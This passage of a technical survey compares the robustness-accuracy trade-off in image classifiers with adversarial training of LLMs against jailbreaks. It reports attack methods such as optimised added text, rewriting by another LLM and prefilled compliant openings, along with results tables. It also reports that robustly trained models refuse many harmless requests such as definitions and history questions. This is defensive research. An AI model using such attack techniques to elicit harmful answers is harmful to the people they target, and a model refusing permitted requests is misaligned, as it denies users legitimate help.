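AdvProp's clean accuracy doesn't settle whether norm-ball robustness makes a classifier less accurate on clean images, because Xie and colleagues designed the method to improve recognition, and its main layers never process attacked images during training. AdvProp also scored 57.6% under PGD on LSUN, but possibly with different layers from those used on clean images. If Poursaeed and colleagues used the main layers for clean images and the auxiliary layers for attacked ones, a deployed classifier could match both scores only if attacked images were identified first. On ImageNet, switching from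 the main to the auxiliary layers lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 to 3.4 points, depending on network size. A network that uses one set of layers for every image may still have to trade clean accuracy for robustness.

### The remaining loss in 2026

Training with large sets of diffusion-generated images has removed much of the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* lists a clean accuracy of 96.0% for an ordinary WRN-28-10. Huang and colleagues report 92.4% for PGD training of this network with 20 million generated images, and 84.6% for PGD training of a slightly deeper network, WRN-34-10, without generated images. Relative to 96.0%, the loss is less than 4 points with generated images and about 11 points without them. This supports the view that poor generalisation causes most of the loss. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, more data would not have narrowed the gap at all. The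 remaining few points could still reflect an unavoidable trade-off.

Clean accuracy falls more on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Huang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 reached 68.3% clean accuracy with a million generated images and 69.9% when diffusion features were added, compared with 80.75% for ordinary training. On ImageNet, adding four million generated images raised clean accuracy from 71.9% to 74.4% for one network and from 73.8% to 74.7% for another.

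*VanillaBench* compares robust models from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same architecture where published figures exist. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy is lower by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. These averages include models from as early as 2018, and on ImageNet the robust models range from 20.5 points below the ordinary network to 0.4 points above it. The ordinary networks come from separate projects with different training recipes. To measure the effect of robust training alone, researchers would have to train both versions with the same recipe and the same generated images, which might raise the ordinary network's accuracy too.

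## The same comparison in language models

Developers train large language models (LLMs) to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often get a harmful answer by rephrasing the request or adding text to it. In adversarial training for LLMs, the counterpart of using PGD on images is perturbing the numbers that represent a prompt's words, and the counterpart of generating an image is sampling a prompt from another model.

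### Perturbing embeddings instead of pixels

An LLM splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. An attacker who types text can only choose among whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt, so searching for the worst addition at every training step takes a lot of computation.

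Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoided this search by perturbing the embeddings directly. Their method, continuous adversarial training, uses harmful requests x, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r. For each request, a ten-step search like PGD looks for the perturbation δ\* that makes h most likely, keeping each token's embedding within a small ball. The weight update then makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely:

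min_θ E[ log p(h | e(x) + δ\*) − log p(r | e(x) + δ\*) ] + L_utility

Here e(x) is the list of embeddings and p is the probability that the LLM assigns to an answer. L_utility is the ordinary loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the LLM from learning to refuse everything.

Making one adversarial example this way took about 128 times less computation than with an earlier method that searched through text, and training as a whole took at least 299 times less. The trained models also resisted attacks written in ordinary text. Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned one model in the same way but without perturbations, and it became no more robust, so the gain did not come from the fine-tuning alone.

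### Where the analogy with images breaks

Every point in a norm ball around an image is another image that an attacker could submit, but most points in a ball around an embedding correspond to no text. Xhonneux and colleagues used balls with a radius of 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. Two embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 times that length apart, so a ball around one would not come close to the other. A low loss throughout the ball therefore rules out almost no real attacks, and the robustness has to carry over from perturbed embeddings to text.

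Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offered an explanation of why training on perturbed embeddings can protect against attacks on the original inputs. They studied simplified transformers that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt, and proved an upper bound on the error under such attacks that falls as the training perturbations grow. The proof covers only linear models, so it suggests a mechanism for real LLMs but doesn't establish one.

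An attack on an LLM also has no label to preserve. A perturbed image of a 7 must still show a 7, but a harmful answer is wrong whatever prompt produced it. This removes much of the labelling problem that affects generated images. However, if a generated prompt is actually harmless, training the LLM to refuse it teaches the LLM to refuse harmless requests.

### Prompts sampled from a diffusion model

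Continuous training starts from a fixed list of harmful requests, and the LLM may learn how those requests are worded. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that both their models and an earlier model trained on text attacks tended to refuse commands but answer polite questions, whether or not the request was harmful. The earlier model refused "Tell me a story" because its training requests had mostly been commands.

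*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, by Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, attributes such failures to poor coverage of natural language. An ordinary LLM learns which answers follow a prompt, but a diffusion language model learns prompts and answers together, so it can also propose prompts likely to precede a given answer. Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, kept the 16 per behaviour that worked best against the LLM they were training, and applied continuous adversarial training to the resulting 1,600 prompts.

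The method resembles diffusion-augmented PGD training for images, but it selects generated data by the opposite criterion. Wang, Pang and colleagues kept the generated images that were easiest for a classifier, while Hu and colleagues kept the prompts that were most effective as attacks.

The sampled prompts also transferred to other LLMs better than those from the two other attacks compared. Latent-search images transferred weakly, probably because the search follows the gradients of one classifier, while the diffusion model generates its prompts without using the target LLM.

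### Each part alone and both together

Hu and colleagues tested their models on 100 other harmful behaviours. A behaviour counts as broken if any attempt produces an answer that an automatic judge scores as harmful. The table gives the share of behaviours broken on Llama3-8B, an LLM with eight billion parameters. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

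| Training | Optimised added text | Rewriting by another LLM | Random changes to the text | Repeated asking | Sampled prompts | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
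| Both | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

When the model was trained with only continuous training or only generated prompts, attacks still broke 88% of behaviours, but different attacks succeeded in each case. Continuous training stopped random changes completely but failed against sampled prompts, while training on generated prompts did the reverse. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern with pixel and latent training on images.

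On Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, adding generated prompts to continuous training lowered the share of broken behaviours from 93% to 18%. Hu and colleagues did not report results for this model trained on generated prompts alone.

The test favours the combined method in one respect, because the sampled-prompt attack uses the same technique that produced the training prompts, and apparently the same diffusion model. Its prompts therefore matched the training prompts in style, even though the behaviours were new. Without this attack, continuous training alone would have looked strong on Llama3-8B, where no other attack succeeded on more than 13% of behaviours.

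The training settings also differed, although Hu and colleagues write that they aligned the optimiser settings and the number of updates. On Llama3-8B, continuous training alone used twice the learning rate and batch size. On Qwen2.5-14B, the combined method searched for 40 steps and continuous training alone for 20, so the longer search could account for part of the improvement. Neither difference seems likely to explain a fall from 88% to 36%, or from 93% to 18%.

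An earlier experiment supports the main result. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) used persuasive paraphrases of harmful requests instead of samples from a diffusion model. They tested 40 behaviours and counted those for which at least one attack succeeded.

| Training | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Continuous only | 82.5% | 92.5% |
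| Paraphrases only | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Both, with perturbations applied to the paraphrases | 25.0% | 15.0% |

Again, each kind of training was weak against a different attack. On Llama3-8B, adding optimised text succeeded on 52.5% of behaviours after training on paraphrases but only 7.5% after training on continuous perturbations. Rewriting by another LLM succeeded on 22.5% after training on paraphrases and 70% after training on continuous perturbations. Applying the perturbations to the paraphrases also worked better than training on each separately, which left attacks succeeding on 37.5% of behaviours.

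Dékány and colleagues also compared training on fresh attacks with training on attacks made in advance against the original model. On Llama3-8B, the share of broken behaviours was 25% with fresh attacks and 52.5% with attacks made in advance. Fresh examples therefore made the model more robust, as they do in PGD training.

A stronger version of this method also trained on some optimised text, and in the original tests attacks succeeded on only 15% of behaviours on Llama3-8B. When Hu and colleagues tested it, attacks succeeded on 77%, nearly all because of sampled prompts. A defence that combines two kinds of training can still fail against a new kind of prompt, and so could Hu and colleagues' own method.

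### The number and quality of generated prompts

With one generated prompt per behaviour, sampled-prompt attacks broke 54% of behaviours on Llama3-8B. With 16, they broke 22%. The rate of answering harmless requests stayed at about 40% throughout. (The main results give 32% for 16 prompts, presumably because the settings differed.)

The effectiveness of the training prompts mattered at least as much as their number. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective prompts out of each 1,000 and another on the 16 least effective, then compared them when both answered harmless requests at the same rate. The model trained on the most effective prompts resisted sampled-prompt attacks on 78% of behaviours, compared with 39% for the other. A model trained on a single effective prompt per behaviour resisted them on 46%, more than the model trained on the 16 least effective.

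Unlike most of the image experiments, this comparison controls for the amount of data. Both models trained on the same number of generated prompts, so the extra robustness came from the content of the prompts.

### A bound on the gap

Hu and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for sampling prompts from a generator. They proved that

|R_pop(θ) − R_diff(θ)| ≤ 2Mε

- θ stands for the LLM's weights.
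- R_pop is the average worst-case loss when harmful answers, and the prompts that lead to them, follow their true distribution in natural language.
- R_diff is the same average when the prompts come from the diffusion model.
- M is a limit on the loss, which must always lie between −M and M.
- ε measures how far the generator's prompts are from real ones, and is not an attack budget here. For each harmful answer, it takes the total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of prompts. It then averages this distance over harmful answers.

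Suppose M is 5 and the generator puts 10% of its probability on the wrong prompts, so ε is 0.1. In the worst case, that 10% moves from prompts with a loss of −5 to prompts with a loss of 5. This changes the average loss by 1, which equals the bound, 2 × 5 × 0.1.

The theorem assumes that ε is small, but nobody knows how to measure it. Researchers have only samples of the true distribution of prompts. Long prompts almost never repeat, so even two samples from the same distribution would have hardly any prompts in common, and researchers could not tell a good generator from a bad one by counting matches. Diverse prompts that transfer between models are encouraging, but they don't give a value for ε.

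The filter makes the assumption harder to defend. Keeping the best 16 of 1,000 prompts means training on about 1.6% of the generator's distribution, so even if the generator were perfect, the distance between the filtered prompts and real ones would be about 0.98. The bound would then be 1.97M, which is almost useless because two averages between −M and M cannot differ by more than 2M. Since the filter improved robustness, the benefit seems to come more from finding effective attacks than from matching natural language.

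There is a further mismatch in the inner search, where Hu and colleagues set no practical limit on the size of the perturbation and relied on the number of steps to restrain it. With no limit, an exact search could turn any prompt into any other of the same length, so the worst-case loss would not depend on the prompt. The choice of prompt matters in practice because a search of 20 or 40 steps is too short to do this.

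Even a small ε would not protect against rare prompts. If the generator never produced a style that makes up 1% of real prompts, the omission would add only about 0.01 to ε, but an attacker could use that style every time.

### Retests in 2026

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, attacked the models that Hu and colleagues had released. At least one attack succeeded for 47% of behaviours on Llama3-8B and 44% on Qwen2.5-14B, up from 36% and 18% in the original evaluation. The increase came mainly from a more effective version of the attack in which another LLM rewrites the request. It succeeded for 38% and 35% of behaviours, up from 8% and 0%. The models still did much better than two older defences for Llama3-8B, which failed on 96% and 98%. The retest did not include versions trained with only one of the two parts.

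In the retest, the Qwen model gave the same refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that," in 99.66% of 100,000 answers to harmful requests. When the first eight tokens of a compliant answer were supplied, it no longer refused directly. It usually produced broken text instead, and complied in a minority of cases. Akhondzadeh and colleagues argue that training on a fixed refusal teaches a model how to begin its answer but not how to recover from a bad beginning.

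Their own method changes the training target. The LLM answers an attack prompt, and at each point in that answer, a frozen copy given the plain request supplies the preferred next token. After this training, at least one attack broke 14% of behaviours on Qwen2.5-14B and 8% on Llama3-8B. The comparison is somewhat uneven because they trained on all the main types of attack used in the test, while Hu and colleagues trained only on sampled prompts and embedding perturbations.

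*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) instead gives difficult examples more weight in continuous training and leaves the embedding attack unchanged.

### Refusals of harmless requests

The counterpart of clean accuracy is the rate at which a model answers harmless requests. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the combined method lowered this rate from 66.0% to 46.4% on Llama3-8B and from 74.8% to 46.4% on Qwen2.5-14B. Continuous training alone lowered it to 46.4% and 54.4%, so adding generated prompts made no difference on the smaller model and reduced the rate by another eight points on the larger one. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most five points, so such tests don't reflect most of the loss in usefulness.

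These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Hu and colleagues found that the original Llama3-8B answered 66% of the harmless requests, while Akhondzadeh and colleagues found 80% and Dékány and colleagues found 98%, so only comparisons within one paper are meaningful.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues broke the refusals down by type of request, with 25 requests of each type. After training with Hu and colleagues' method, Qwen2.5-14B refused 76% of harmless requests for definitions and 56% of those about historical events. It had refused none of these before. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' own method made the problem worse on this model, lowering the overall rate of answers from 50.0% to 31.2%. Some of the model's refusals involved harmless uses of words such as "kill", which suggests that it reacts to vocabulary more than to meaning.

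### Attackers that keep learning

Some researchers train the prompt-writing attacker and the defender together, much as earlier work trained learned attackers against image classifiers. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one LLM plays both roles. It rewrites a request to get past its own defences and then answers the rewritten request, and automatic judges score the result. The attacker also rewrites harmless requests, to limit needless refusals. It earns a reward for keeping each request's original intent, because the intent must still match its label of harmful or harmless, just as the digit in a generated image must match its label.

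When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, its prompts converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns. Training both together made the prompts 17.8% more diverse by one measure. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained two LLMs in alternation and compared this to the contest between a GAN's generator and discriminator. Their attacker lost diversity even though the defender kept changing, and two recent remedies did not fix this. The two groups used different training algorithms, which may explain the different results. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that training against a narrow range of attacks may leave the defender vulnerable to unfamiliar ones.
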